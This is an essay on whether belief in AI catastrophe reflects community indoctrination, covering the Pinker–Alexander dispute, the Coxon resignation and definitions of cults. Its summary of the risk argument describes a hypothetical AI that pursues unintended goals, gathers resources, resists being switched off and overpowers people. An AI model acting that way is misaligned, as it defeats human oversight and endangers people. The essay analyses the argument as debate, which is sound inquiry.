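# Is belief in AI catastrophe the product of a cult? Pinker's charge and how to tell indoctrination from independent agreement

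## The dispute between Pinker and the people who warn of AI catastrophe

AI risk advocates, whom their critics call "doomers", argue in public that advanced artificial intelligence could kill humanity or permanently disempower it. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychology professor who has written a dozen books on language, the mind and human progress, is one of the best-known critics and has disputed the advocates' case for at least ten years. Most of his objections concern what intelligence is and why a clever machine would want to hurt anyone. He has also claimed that the advocates' view comes more from the habits of a close community than from the strength of the reasons for it. Other critics put this more bluntly and call the community a cult.

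### Who the advocates are

Rationalists are a community, centred in the San Francisco Bay Area, that grew around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet forum LessWrong. They try to reason in explicit probabilities and catch their own biases, and many of them worried about AI long before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Some of its members pay for mosquito nets, and others work on AI risk. Many people who warn of AI catastrophe work at the AI companies whose products they fear, and others are academic computer scientists.

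These groups share some but not all of their members. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who became Pinker's main opponent in 2026, is a Rationalist and co-wrote a well-known forecast of AI catastrophe. Scott Aaronson spent his career on the theory of quantum computing before he took a year at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to think about AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of modern AI research, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad.

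Some people don't fit into either camp. In a 2022 email debate about GPT-3, an early language model, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was, like Pinker, struck more by its blunders than by its abilities. But Aaronson reports in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* that Hofstadter also said the future power of such systems terrified him. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, says he is himself committed to rationality and effective altruism, at least in their "original, lower-case versions". So a theory about "the community" fits some advocates much better than others. Even if Alexander believes in AI catastrophe because of his friends, showing that Hinton believes in it for a similar reason would take further evidence.

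### The core argument and its vocabulary

People who warn of AI catastrophe argue roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task, and they may succeed. Training rewards good behaviour, but it does not let engineers specify a system's goals in advance or reliably identify them afterwards, so a system may end up with goals its makers did not intend. Whatever its goals are, it will usually achieve more of them if it has more resources and cannot be switched off, which puts it in conflict with the people who control the resources and the switch. If it is far more capable than they are, it will win that conflict, even if it does not hate anyone.

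Advocates repeat a few phrases whenever they present this argument, and these are the obvious candidates for a catechism, a fixed set of propositions that members of a group share and repeat in much the same words. One is the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This is only a claim about what is possible, so it does not make a hostile machine likely. Advocates use it to rebut the idea that any sufficiently intelligent system would see that killing people is wrong and so refrain. They sometimes point to psychopaths, who can often reason well about moral rules but do not care about them. Not everyone who works on AI safety accepts the thesis. Aaronson rejects its practical form because he thinks that anyone who accepts it must stop regarding education and knowledge as means of moral improvement.

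*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the example of a machine whose only task is to settle a hard mathematical conjecture. The task is not about the outside world, but more computers would help, so the machine has a reason to acquire every computer it can. The *paperclip maximiser* is a thought experiment that combines orthogonality and instrumental convergence. In it, a very capable system with the goal of making paperclips turns all available matter, including human bodies, into paperclips. Most advocates use it as an illustration, much as physicists use frictionless planes, while critics tend to treat it as a forecast.

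Pinker's objections have hardly changed since 2016, when Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* quoted him on the "alpha-male psychology" that he thinks people project onto machines. The fullest early version is in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), from which Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* is adapted. He argues there that goals do not follow from intelligence. In his view, humans want to dominate because natural selection is a competition, and a machine that people design need not inherit the trait. He also argues that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, each good at some problems and useless for others, rather than a single power that varies only in amount. All of these mechanisms are limited by what they can learn from observation and experiment. He calls the paperclip maximiser self-refuting because it requires engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful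 machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world untested, and a machine that can rearrange matter but cannot work out what people meant.

Alexander (2026) replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that he needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good argument for a limit just below human level. He adds that abilities tend to rise together. The models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in these skills, and psychologists have found a similar general factor in rats and primates. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard of the dispute, summarises Alexander's answer on goals as the claim that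 a machine can acquire aims its builders never intended.

Alexander has the stronger argument about whether intelligence comes in amounts. Pinker once compared the general factor in human IQ scores to horsepower, a meaningful quantity that does not explain how cars move. But a car with more horsepower is still faster, and the risk argument requires only that more intelligent systems be more capable, not that anyone can explain why. Pinker's point about experiment is harder to dismiss, since the correlation of abilities across models has no bearing on how fast a laboratory can grow cells.

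The two sides agree more about goals than they seem to. When Pinker writes that being smart is not the same as wanting something, his claim is close to the orthogonality thesis. He concludes that there is no reason to expect a machine to seek power. The advocates conclude that there is no reason to expect it to share human values, and they use instrumental convergence to argue that it would seek power anyway, as a means to its goals. Pinker therefore has to refute instrumental convergence, which his remark about alpha males does not address. His remark about machines that misunderstand their instructions does apply to the crudest paperclip stories, but it has less force against a machine that understands what people want and pursues something else.

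### From a book chapter to an open quarrel

*Enlightenment Now* makes these objections in a chapter on existential threats, which argues that many predicted apocalypses are overblown. A journalist and scholar of existential risk responded with *A detailed critique of one section*, which accuses Pinker of misquoting sources and ignoring contradictory evidence. In June 2022, Aaronson published an exchange of essays with Pinker on his blog that was friendlier and examined the chapter's claims about AI more closely.

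Pinker had written that the idea of "general intelligence" in machines was meaningless. Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence, but said that a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, a thousand times faster, would surely count. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, he argued, it would find special relativity within hours, and if it were joined by sped-up copies of other great minds, ordinary humans would have little left to contribute. Pinker replied that the space of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching it a thousand times faster makes little difference. He added that science also depends on particle accelerators and clinical trials, which would not run any faster. Aaronson answered the first point by noting that his imagined machine already had Einstein's gift for finding shortcuts, which is what makes a search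 through an exponential space feasible for anyone. He had partly granted the second in advance, when he remarked that his Einstein would wait an excruciatingly long time for experimental results. In a second round that July, Aaronson named the coherence of "superintelligence" as a main crux of their disagreement.

In 2022, Pinker listed mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people and deception as real dangers of AI. He said each needed its own remedy, and he doubted that a general theory of AI safety would help with any of them.

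In early 2023 the writer Richard Hanania published an article on diminishing returns to intelligence, which led to an email discussion with Pinker. Hanania says in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* that the discussion shifted his own views. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprints the harshest passage, in which Pinker complains that the advocates build a chain of dubious assumptions, with each link compounding their ignorance, and calls this an occupational hazard of their community. His complaint is partly about arithmetic. If an argument has four steps and each has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before, the whole argument has about a 41% chance of holding; at 50% a step, the chance falls to about 6%. Small differences in judgement about each step therefore produce large differences in P(doom), the usual shorthand for a person's stated probability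 of an AI catastrophe. However, more than one chain may end in disaster, so the overall probability could be higher than that of any single chain, and even 6% would be alarming.

The dispute became a public event on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, after about three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. Coxon also said that researchers see the hazard but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment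 is the attempt to give AI systems the goals their makers intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.

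Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and paddo counted 169 million views by 13 September. A nearly identical message from Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million views. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Little in the argument was new. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the technology.

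Skeptics had long suspected that such warnings were a form of advertising. Coxon denied that his was, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, rejects the prediction of extinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), but he defends Coxon against false stories about his career and values the posts as testimony about what people inside the companies think. Other critics were less careful. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of accounts that accused advocates of running a paid influence campaign, and argues that industry insiders and political groups did much to spread the accusation.

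Alexander lost patience with Pinker's social media posts during these weeks. On 20 September he said Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in his open letter of 26 September because, he argued, debates before an audience reward zingers and reduce a complex question to two sides. He apologised for any unintended offence but stood by the word "preposterous" for most of the scenarios. In his reply of 6 October, Alexander conceded that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on the subject was dishonourable.

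Pinker (2026) replied at far greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the grimmer ending of "AI 2027", the forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In that ending, an AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker also cites Alexander's own estimates of the chance that AI will end humanity, which range from one in five to one in three. In Robbins's summary, Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points" and considers a machine's dependence on chips and electricity supplied by humans a safeguard against disaster. Robbins also notes that Pinker and Alexander both consider AI dangerous and want it regulated. On 27 November Pinker made his case on a podcast, which Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduces by asking where the precise-sounding odds come from.

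### Arguments about AI and evidence about believers

That question can be about whether the reasons support the number or about what sort of process produced it. Philosophers describe this as the difference between first-order arguments, which concern the matter itself, and higher-order evidence, which concerns how reliably somebody formed a belief about it.

Suppose an exhausted traveller adds up the receipts from a trip and gets 840 euros. The receipts are first-order evidence about the cost, and the traveller's exhaustion is higher-order evidence. The exhaustion is a good reason to trust the sum less until someone has checked it, though it doesn't indicate whether the true total is higher or lower. Higher-order evidence can also raise confidence. If a friend also gets 840, the traveller can be a little more confident, provided the friend added the receipts separately and didn't copy the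 figure from the traveller's notebook.

Pinker's claim that intelligence does not bring a lust for power is a first-order argument, and its soundness doesn't depend on who makes it. His claim about the community is higher-order. It affects how much weight an outsider should give to the agreement of so many clever people, but even if it is entirely true, it doesn't make AI any safer. Alexander also uses higher-order evidence when he holds Pinker's past forecasts against him, so neither side can object to such evidence in principle.

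The Coxon affair produced much that looks like higher-order evidence, but some of it is worthless. Lichtenberg borrows the idea of an availability cascade from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, so the 169 million views do not make Coxon more credible than Leike. Hubinger's estimate deserves more weight because he is close to the work, but how much more depends on whether he reached it independently of the people who already believed it.

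A traveller who adds up receipts while exhausted can check the sum in the morning, and after that the exhaustion no longer matters. Nobody can yet check the argument about superintelligence in this way, because nobody has a superintelligent system to examine, and most people lack the time and training to work through the technical steps themselves. They have to rely, at least in part, on who believes the conclusion and how those people came to believe it.

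## The indoctrination argument, premise by premise

### What Pinker has said about the community

Pinker's fullest account of how the advocates came by their beliefs is a single paragraph in a March 2023 email exchange with Hanania, which Marginal Revolution reprinted. He writes that discussions of AI catastrophe are "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, the history of technology and even real AI. He blames a "bad epistemic habit" of building long chains of hypotheticals, which he also sees in parts of the Rationalist and effective altruist movements, where some of the same people are members. He traces the habit back at least to when effective altruists went from preventing malaria to imagining a galaxy of supercomputers running trillions of uploaded minds. He calls it an occupational hazard of belonging to a community that "distinguishes itself by raw brainpower".

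An occupational hazard comes from the work people do, as lung disease does for miners, so it doesn't require indoctrination. Pinker doesn't explain how the hazard operates here, but the most likely mechanism is status. If people in a group earn respect by following a long and surprising deduction to its end, someone who points out that the fourth step ignores how slowly factories get built will earn little. Long deductions will then accumulate even if everyone is free to object. A story in which the cleverest agent always wins would also appeal to people who are proud of being clever. Hanania suggested a milder cause in the same exchange. He wondered whether arguments over the general factor in IQ scores, and the bad objections raised against it, had primed people in the group to see intelligence as a single scale that extends across species and to machines.

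That December, in Quillette's *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*, an interviewer asked Pinker what the AI safety movement gets wrong about intelligence. He criticized the movement's arguments rather than its community. He repeated his complaints about projected human motives and improbable scenarios, and added that the advocates mistake deep learning, the current fashion in AI research, for intelligence itself. A person could make all of these mistakes without belonging to any community. The interviewer had also asked whether secular people channel their religious impulses into new forms of worship. Pinker doubted it, saying that people are always open to strange beliefs but that religion isn't a drive like hunger that demands a substitute. That view makes it awkward for him to join the critics who call belief in AI catastrophe a substitute for lost religion.

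The record for 2026 is harder to sort out, because much of the quarrel is about social media posts. Alexander wrote on X on 20 September that Pinker's main contribution had been "to say, or to boost other people saying" insulting things: that the advocates fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, that they are paranoid, and that people should laugh them out of the room. His list doesn't separate what Pinker said from what he boosted. Pinker replied in his open letter that the accusation puzzled him, that he had never called Alexander "paranoid" or a "weird moron", and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He stands by the word "preposterous" only as a description of scenarios.

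Neither "cult" nor "catechism" appears in the 2023 paragraph or in the passage of the letter where Pinker defends himself. On this evidence, neither word comes from him, although other critics use "cult" freely.

Pinker's distinction between ideas and persons is sound, and he has been generous to Alexander in the past. Pinker (2021), in *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*, ranked Alexander's essays above 99% of the opinion pieces in the mainstream media and regretted that the New York Times could see him only through its own political and cultural obsessions. But an explanation of why people hold a belief is about the people, and "occupational hazard" is a claim about how membership affects their judgement. Some of Pinker's recent language also comes close to criticising people rather than ideas. According to the satirical summary by Robbins,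 he calls concern for the suffering of machines "depraved", a word that suggests a moral failing more than a mistaken inference.

### The argument in five steps

Pinker hasn't laid his remarks out as a formal argument. The strongest one that a critic could build from them goes like this:

1. Members of the community share an unusual package of claims and express them in the same words.
2. People who reasoned separately would rarely arrive at that package.
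3. So social transmission, meaning that members picked the claims up from one another, is the best explanation of their agreement.
4. When a belief spreads in this way, the number of people who hold it is weak evidence that it is true.
5. So outsiders should discount the community's agreement when they decide how worried to be.

This argument is better than the word "cult" suggests. It doesn't require a leader, a compound or brainwashing, and it would apply even to a group of kind and honest people, so a critic can make it without settling the disputed definitions of a cult or of indoctrination. Even if every step holds, it only removes one reason for outsiders to worry about AI.

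### A package of claims in the same words

For the first premise to be true, members would have to accept certain claims far more often than other people with a similar education, and they would have to use the same wording. They do share wording, since few people outside these circles talk about instrumental convergence or ask each other for a P(doom). But every specialised field has its jargon, and physicists' shared use of "entropy" isn't a sign of indoctrination. It would be stronger evidence if members could recite the phrases but not restate the ideas. Anyone can test this by asking an advocate to explain instrumental convergence without mentioning paperclips or Minsky's conjecture-solving machine.

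There does seem to be a standard doctrine. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explains why he doesn't fully accept Yudkowsky's scenario, which he calls the "Orthodox AI doom scenario". A sympathetic insider wouldn't use the word "orthodox" if everyone held their own version.

However, members argue in public about the foundations of their beliefs. In his post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson announced that he would debate the orthogonality thesis with Nate Soares at LessOnline, a Rationalist blogging conference in Berkeley. Soares and Yudkowsky wrote the book of the same name, and Aaronson describes the thesis as a crucial underpinning of their case. A group that enforced its doctrine would be unlikely to give a critic of its central belief a place on the programme. Aaronson is hardly hostile to the argument, and in the same post he urges readers to give it some credit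 because Yudkowsky and Soares saw further ahead than he did.

Other quarrels are weaker evidence. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the Rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) bluntly criticises Alexander, one of the community's most admired writers, for opposing a strategy called SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). Mowshowitz thinks that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need an extremely good reason not to stop, and he says that much of Alexander's post falls below Alexander's own standards. But both men favour a global pause, and Mowshowitz concedes that their practical differences are smaller than they look. They disagree about what to do once one accepts that AI might kill everyone, so we can learn little from their quarrel about how each of them came to accept it.

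People who use the same words may also believe different things. In *Varieties of doom*, a writer who sometimes gives a P(doom) of 12% complains that the number never matched any specific belief, because "doom" combines several concepts. The writer also rejects the convention that anyone above 10% is a "doomer" for whom the right course of action is already obvious. A critic who counted everyone above 10% as a believer would overestimate how much they agree.

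A weaker version of the premise holds. Members share a vocabulary and the belief that AI might well kill everyone, but they differ widely over how likely this is, how it would happen and what to do about it.

### Whether people would get there separately

The chance that someone accepts a whole set of claims depends partly on whether the claims support each other. Suppose there are six claims, and one in five thoughtful people accepts each. If the claims are unrelated, only about one person in 15,600 will accept all six, so a roomful of people who do would need an explanation. But if the claims support each other, so that someone who accepts the first has an 80% chance of accepting each of the next five in turn, about one person in fifteen will accept all six, and a roomful of them would not be very surprising.

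The core argument about AI is mostly of the connected kind. Someone who accepts that machines will far outperform humans, and that engineers can't reliably set the machines' goals, is already most of the way to the conclusion. Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Both spoke up before Yudkowsky was born in 1979 and before there was a community to copy. These precedents don't include the full modern argument or its short timelines, but they show that people have arrived at its central worry on their own.

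Beliefs that don't logically depend on each other are better evidence for Pinker's side. Yudkowsky's early writings argue that AI is dangerous, and they also argue for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. The argument about AI depends on neither of the other two. If Rationalists accept all three far more often than comparable people elsewhere, a shared chain of reasoning about AI cannot explain it. They must have learned the other two beliefs from each other or from the same author, or else the community attracts people who are unusually drawn to such ideas.

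Pinker's own example, the galaxy of uploaded minds, is less useful to him. Some effective altruists think the loss of those future minds would make extinction much worse, but that has no bearing on how likely extinction is. A person who finds the whole vision ridiculous can still object to being killed by AI in 2030.

### Transmission and its rivals

Even if hardly anyone would assemble the package alone, a group can come to agree without copying. People who already found the idea plausible may have sought each other out. Alexander points out that the company leaders who now warn about AI gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before there was an industry. He uses this to refute the theory that the warnings are a commercial trick, and it works well for that, but it doesn't show where the leaders got the idea. They may have picked it up from Yudkowsky's circle,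 or joined the circle because they already held it.

Pinker's own account of the error suggests another explanation for the shared belief. If projecting a human lust for power onto machines is as easy as he says, thousands of people will do it independently, just as thousands of people separately see the moon as larger near the horizon. They would all be wrong without having copied anyone. The more natural the error, the less we need the community's influence to explain it. Pinker could reply that the two explanations combine, since a group may preserve and reward a mistake to which each member was already prone. Skeptics and advocates alike seem to find that plausible when the subject is some other group, but it is a more complicated claim than "they got it from each other" and needs more evidence.

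The order of events would help decide between these explanations. Transmission predicts that people adopt the belief after they make friends in the community, and that some of them lose it when they drift away, even if nothing has changed in AI. Shared evidence predicts that people adopt it after a striking new model appears, wherever they live and whomever they know. Selection predicts that they held it, or something close to it, before they joined the community. The phrases members share don't help decide, because they are consistent with all three explanations.

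### What transmission does to the evidence

The fourth step is true of rumours. A belief's popularity is weak evidence for it if the belief would have spread just as well had it been false. Philosophers call an argument that relies on this a debunking argument. But most knowledge also spreads from person to person. Nearly everyone who believes that the continents move learned it from a teacher, in the teacher's words, and couldn't reconstruct the evidence. Their belief is reasonable because it originally came from geologists who took measurements and would have noticed if they were wrong.

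So a critic has to show both that the advocates learned their view from each other and that nobody along the chain checked it, or that the checks were too weak to catch a mistake. Pinker's complaint about untethered reasoning is most relevant here, because a community that reasons far beyond experience has few chances to discover its mistakes, whether or not its members copy each other.

If one person persuades a hundred others, their agreement is "weak evidence" in the sense that it adds less support than their number suggests, but it doesn't count against the belief. An outsider has roughly one person's judgement to go on, and perhaps a little more, because a hundred clever people heard the argument and didn't find a flaw in it.

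The same discount applies to the skeptics. Hanania says that before he looked into the subject he already knew two of the smartest opponents of AI doom, Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson, and that talking to them shifted his views quite a bit. In his interview with Quillette, Pinker credits one of his arguments against deep learning to Marcus, his former student and collaborator. These ties don't make the skeptics a cult, but if knowing a believer personally makes someone's belief less informative, the same is true of doubt. The discount may well be smaller for the skeptics, because they don't have a shared forum, shared houses and a conference in Berkeley.

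### How far to discount

Suppose an outsider puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, then hears that hundreds of clever people put it above 10%, and raises the estimate to 15%. If the indoctrination argument succeeds completely, the outsider should go back to 3%. Critics who treat the argument as a reason to go to zero are mistaken, because the original 3% never depended on those people's views.

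The argument may also not cover everyone who believes in AI catastrophe, because it applies only to people who got their view from the community. To use it against Hinton, or against the academics who answered surveys about extinction, a critic would have to show that their views came from the community too. Coxon is harder to classify than he seems, because at OpenAI and Anthropic he could have absorbed his colleagues' opinion or formed his own from what he saw the models do, and he probably did some of both.

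The discount applies only to testimony. A reader who can follow the argument about instrumental convergence should weigh the argument itself, and its origins then matter much less. Pinker does engage with that argument when he writes about intelligence and goals, so he doesn't always substitute sociology for reasons. Other critics have relied on the sociology more heavily.

### Harsher versions of the charge

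The software developer Maciej Cegłowski gave the best-known early version in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO is coming and humanity must prepare. After an hour, they have answered every question and convinced you completely. Weighing their arguments is the inside view. On the outside view, you notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you shut the door. Cegłowski also thinks the arguments for superintelligence are bad, and gives many reasons, but he says the look of AI alarmism should make people hesitate even if the arguments persuade them.

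Cegłowski is right that losing an argument to a more practised opponent is poor evidence that the opponent is correct, though clever people often resist this. But the outside view depends on which features one chooses to notice. In the eighteenth century the Quakers wore odd clothes, held silent meetings and told their neighbours that slavery was an abomination, and a sensible person following Cegłowski's rule would have dismissed them too. The view from outside has also changed since 2016, because the people warning about AI now include a Nobel laureate and the chief executive of Anthropic.

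Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, does use the word "cult". His 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* compares AI risk advocates to the supporters of Prohibition, who included Baptists with moral objections to alcohol and bootleggers who profited from the ban. He says that some of the advocates who look like Baptists are paid to be doomers, and that "AI risk" has become a Californian cult in the long Western tradition of apocalyptic movements. Pinker's paragraph describes how a habit of reasoning spreads, whereas Andreessen mostly points to the advocates' financial motives and their resemblance to earlier apocalyptic movements. His objection that they have no testable hypothesis is much better, and it doesn't depend on their being a community.

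Andreessen's own side also resembles a religion. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, the political scientist Henry Farrell compares the split between doomers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, to a religious schism. Andreessen is a leading accelerationist, and his October 2023 manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints". If both sides look religious, an outsider can't use that resemblance to decide which to believe.

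Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, draw the boundary elsewhere. They use the acronym TESCREAL, which was in public use by 2023, for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper they argue that these movements have overlapping members and common roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They place people who fear superintelligence and people who are racing to build it in the same group. Torres is also a critic of Pinker, and in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* accused him of fighting "a small village of straw men". Ozy Brennan replied in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, that the TESCREAL thesis lumps together people who disagree about basic questions.

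Brennan's objection is especially strong here, because bundling more outlooks together makes the first premise harder to defend. Very few people hold all seven, and those who do don't represent everyone who worries about AI. The history of the movements may explain why some members find certain futures attractive, but it has little bearing on whether engineers can control a system more capable than they are.

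In *The cult of AI armageddon*, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) focuses more on whether believers in AI catastrophe are honest than on how the belief spreads. She describes effective altruism as an extremely well-funded ideology whose followers think they are uniquely able to prevent disasters, and whose broadly utilitarian ethics permits an occasional lie for the greater good. Her evidence is mostly about funding. Anthropic received millions from the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn and from Sam Bankman-Fried, and Moskovitz also put money into OpenAI early on. She adds that effective altruists on OpenAI's board temporarily removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

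These links are real evidence of influence, and readers should know about them, but they don't establish that anyone is pretending. Removing Altman was an odd thing for board members to do if their fears were a sales pitch. Critics also often treat Stock's version and the indoctrination argument as one, though the two are in tension, because an indoctrinated person believes what he says and a dissembler doesn't. Alexander's evidence that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell is a strong reason to doubt that they were dissembling. It doesn't weaken the indoctrination argument, and even supports it a little, since a belief that formed early, among friends, is what we would expect if that argument were right.

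### Judging the people when the argument is too hard

Alexander objects to using all of this in place of argument. Saying that someone lives in an unusual household doesn't answer their claim that a machine would seek resources whatever its final goal. Alexander wrote in October that he would have liked to put Pinker on a stage, read Pinker's words back to him and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. Pinker used "Really? Really?" as the first heading of his November essay.

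Some years earlier, Alexander had defended Pinker's right to a hearing on much the same ground. A page of quotations headed *Steven Pinker* records his advice to people who said they had lost all respect for Pinker over AI. He told them that respect didn't matter. Pinker was a "black box" that produced ideas for them to evaluate, and if half of the ideas were false, with luck they would be obviously false and easy to reject. The rule is attractive, but Alexander broke it when he set out to impugn Pinker's honour. It also assumes that readers can tell which ideas are false, which most readers can't do on a technical question.

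In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) argues that the history of the Rationalist community matters because its alumni now ask the public to trust them about AI. In the Chinese translation, Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), he says that to judge how serious the warning is, people must first know who is giving it. According to Huxiu's summary, the people who evaluate AI and the people whose work they evaluate belong to one core circle of forty or fifty acquaintances, with no rules to prevent conflicts of interest. Much of the essay consists of allegations about sex, abuse and politics, which wouldn't change the odds of a catastrophe even if they were all accurate. But the claim about the circle of acquaintances bears directly on whether one evaluator's agreement with another is worth anything as evidence.

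In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when experts disagree: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, the verdict of those who assess expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Most of the respectable charges on both sides fit this list. Stock's financial links are evidence about interests. Alexander cites a track record when he recalls that Pinker doubted in 2023 that chatbots would improve exponentially, and critics may do the same with the advocates' forecasts. Being male or living unconventionally isn't on the list, and it is hard to see how either could be added without an argument that connects it to bad judgement about machines.

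It is possible to accept some of a person's claims and reject others. Marcus, who thinks the extinction forecast is absurd, separates the statements Coxon is in a position to make from those outside his expertise, and complains that the media rarely do the same. By that standard, Coxon's report of what his colleagues believe deserves more weight than his view of whether humanity will survive the decade. Duncan's proposed remedy, as Huxiu reports it, follows the same logic. He allows that Coxon may be entirely sincere, but wants compulsory declarations of interest, replication by people outside Coxon's circle, and external oversight.

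## What makes a group a cult

Critics who call AI risk advocates a cult rarely say which meaning of the word they intend. Sociologists of religion use it for small groups with new beliefs, some psychiatrists use it for groups that break down and remake how a person thinks, and most other people use it for any group that seems sinister. Critics also apply the word to different groups, and it may fit one but not the others. Some mean a few small circles that formed around the Rationalists, some mean the Rationalists of the Bay Area, and some mean everyone who thinks AI could be catastrophic.

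### Groups with new beliefs

The sociological meaning of "cult" is the mildest, and it is close to the opposite of the walled compound the word now brings to mind. Colin Campbell's entry *Cult* in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society traces it to the German scholar Ernst Troeltsch, who described a mystical and very individualistic kind of religion that produced, at most, small and passing groups. In 1932 the sociologist Howard Becker called such groups "cults". A cult in this sense is a loose gathering of seekers around a shared interest or an inspiring teacher, and most of them soon move on to something else.

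Stark and Bainbridge (1979) tried to clarify the field's concepts in *Of Churches, Sects, and Cults*. The University of Virginia's *Cult Group Controversies* quotes the definitions from their later book: a church is a conventional religious organization, a sect is a deviant one with traditional beliefs, and a cult is a deviant one with novel beliefs. "Deviant" means only that the surrounding society finds the group odd, so the same group can be a cult in one country and ordinary in another. *Cults and Sects* gives the example of the Hare Krishnas, who count as a cult in the West because westerners see the whole Hindu tradition as foreign.

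Stark and Bainbridge also sorted cults by how much they ask of people. According to ICSA Today, a magazine about cultic groups, members of an *audience cult* only take in information, such as from a series of lectures. Members of a *client cult* want a particular benefit, such as psychotherapy, and a *cult movement* demands high commitment. *Cults and Sects* adds that a popular author's following can be an audience cult.

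Yudkowsky's readers resemble an audience cult, and people who pay for a workshop on clear thinking resemble the members of a client cult. But Stark and Bainbridge were defining kinds of religion, by which they meant something with supernatural assumptions, and most Rationalists are atheists. Even without that requirement, the label would do little to support a charge of indoctrination, because it depends on how unusual a group's beliefs are, not on how members came to hold them. Any group whose religion is new and unpopular is a cult by this definition, including the first Christians in Rome.

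### Lifton's eight criteria

For that, critics usually turn to the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, studied the programme by which the Chinese Communists tried to remake people's minds, and drew from it eight criteria for judging any environment:

1. Milieu control: the group controls what members see, read and say, and tries to control what they tell themselves.
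2. Mystical manipulation: leaders provoke feelings and behaviour that seem to arise spontaneously, and a higher purpose justifies the trick.
3. The demand for purity: everything is either pure or corrupt, and nobody manages to be pure enough.
4. The cult of confession: members must keep exposing their faults, including faults they don't have.
5. The sacred science: the doctrine is beyond question and also supposedly scientific.
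6. Loading the language: stock phrases replace thinking.
7. Doctrine over person: when a member's own experience contradicts the doctrine, the experience has to give way.
8. The dispensing of existence: the group decides who has a right to exist.

Two of these bear on the idea of a catechism. Lifton uses "sacred science" to mean a combination of reverence and logic. Members may not question the basic assumptions and must revere the people who first stated them, but they also believe that the doctrine is logically airtight. They therefore see anyone who objects as both wicked and "unscientific". Lifton thought this could be very comforting, because it offers logical certainty along with the warmth of faith.

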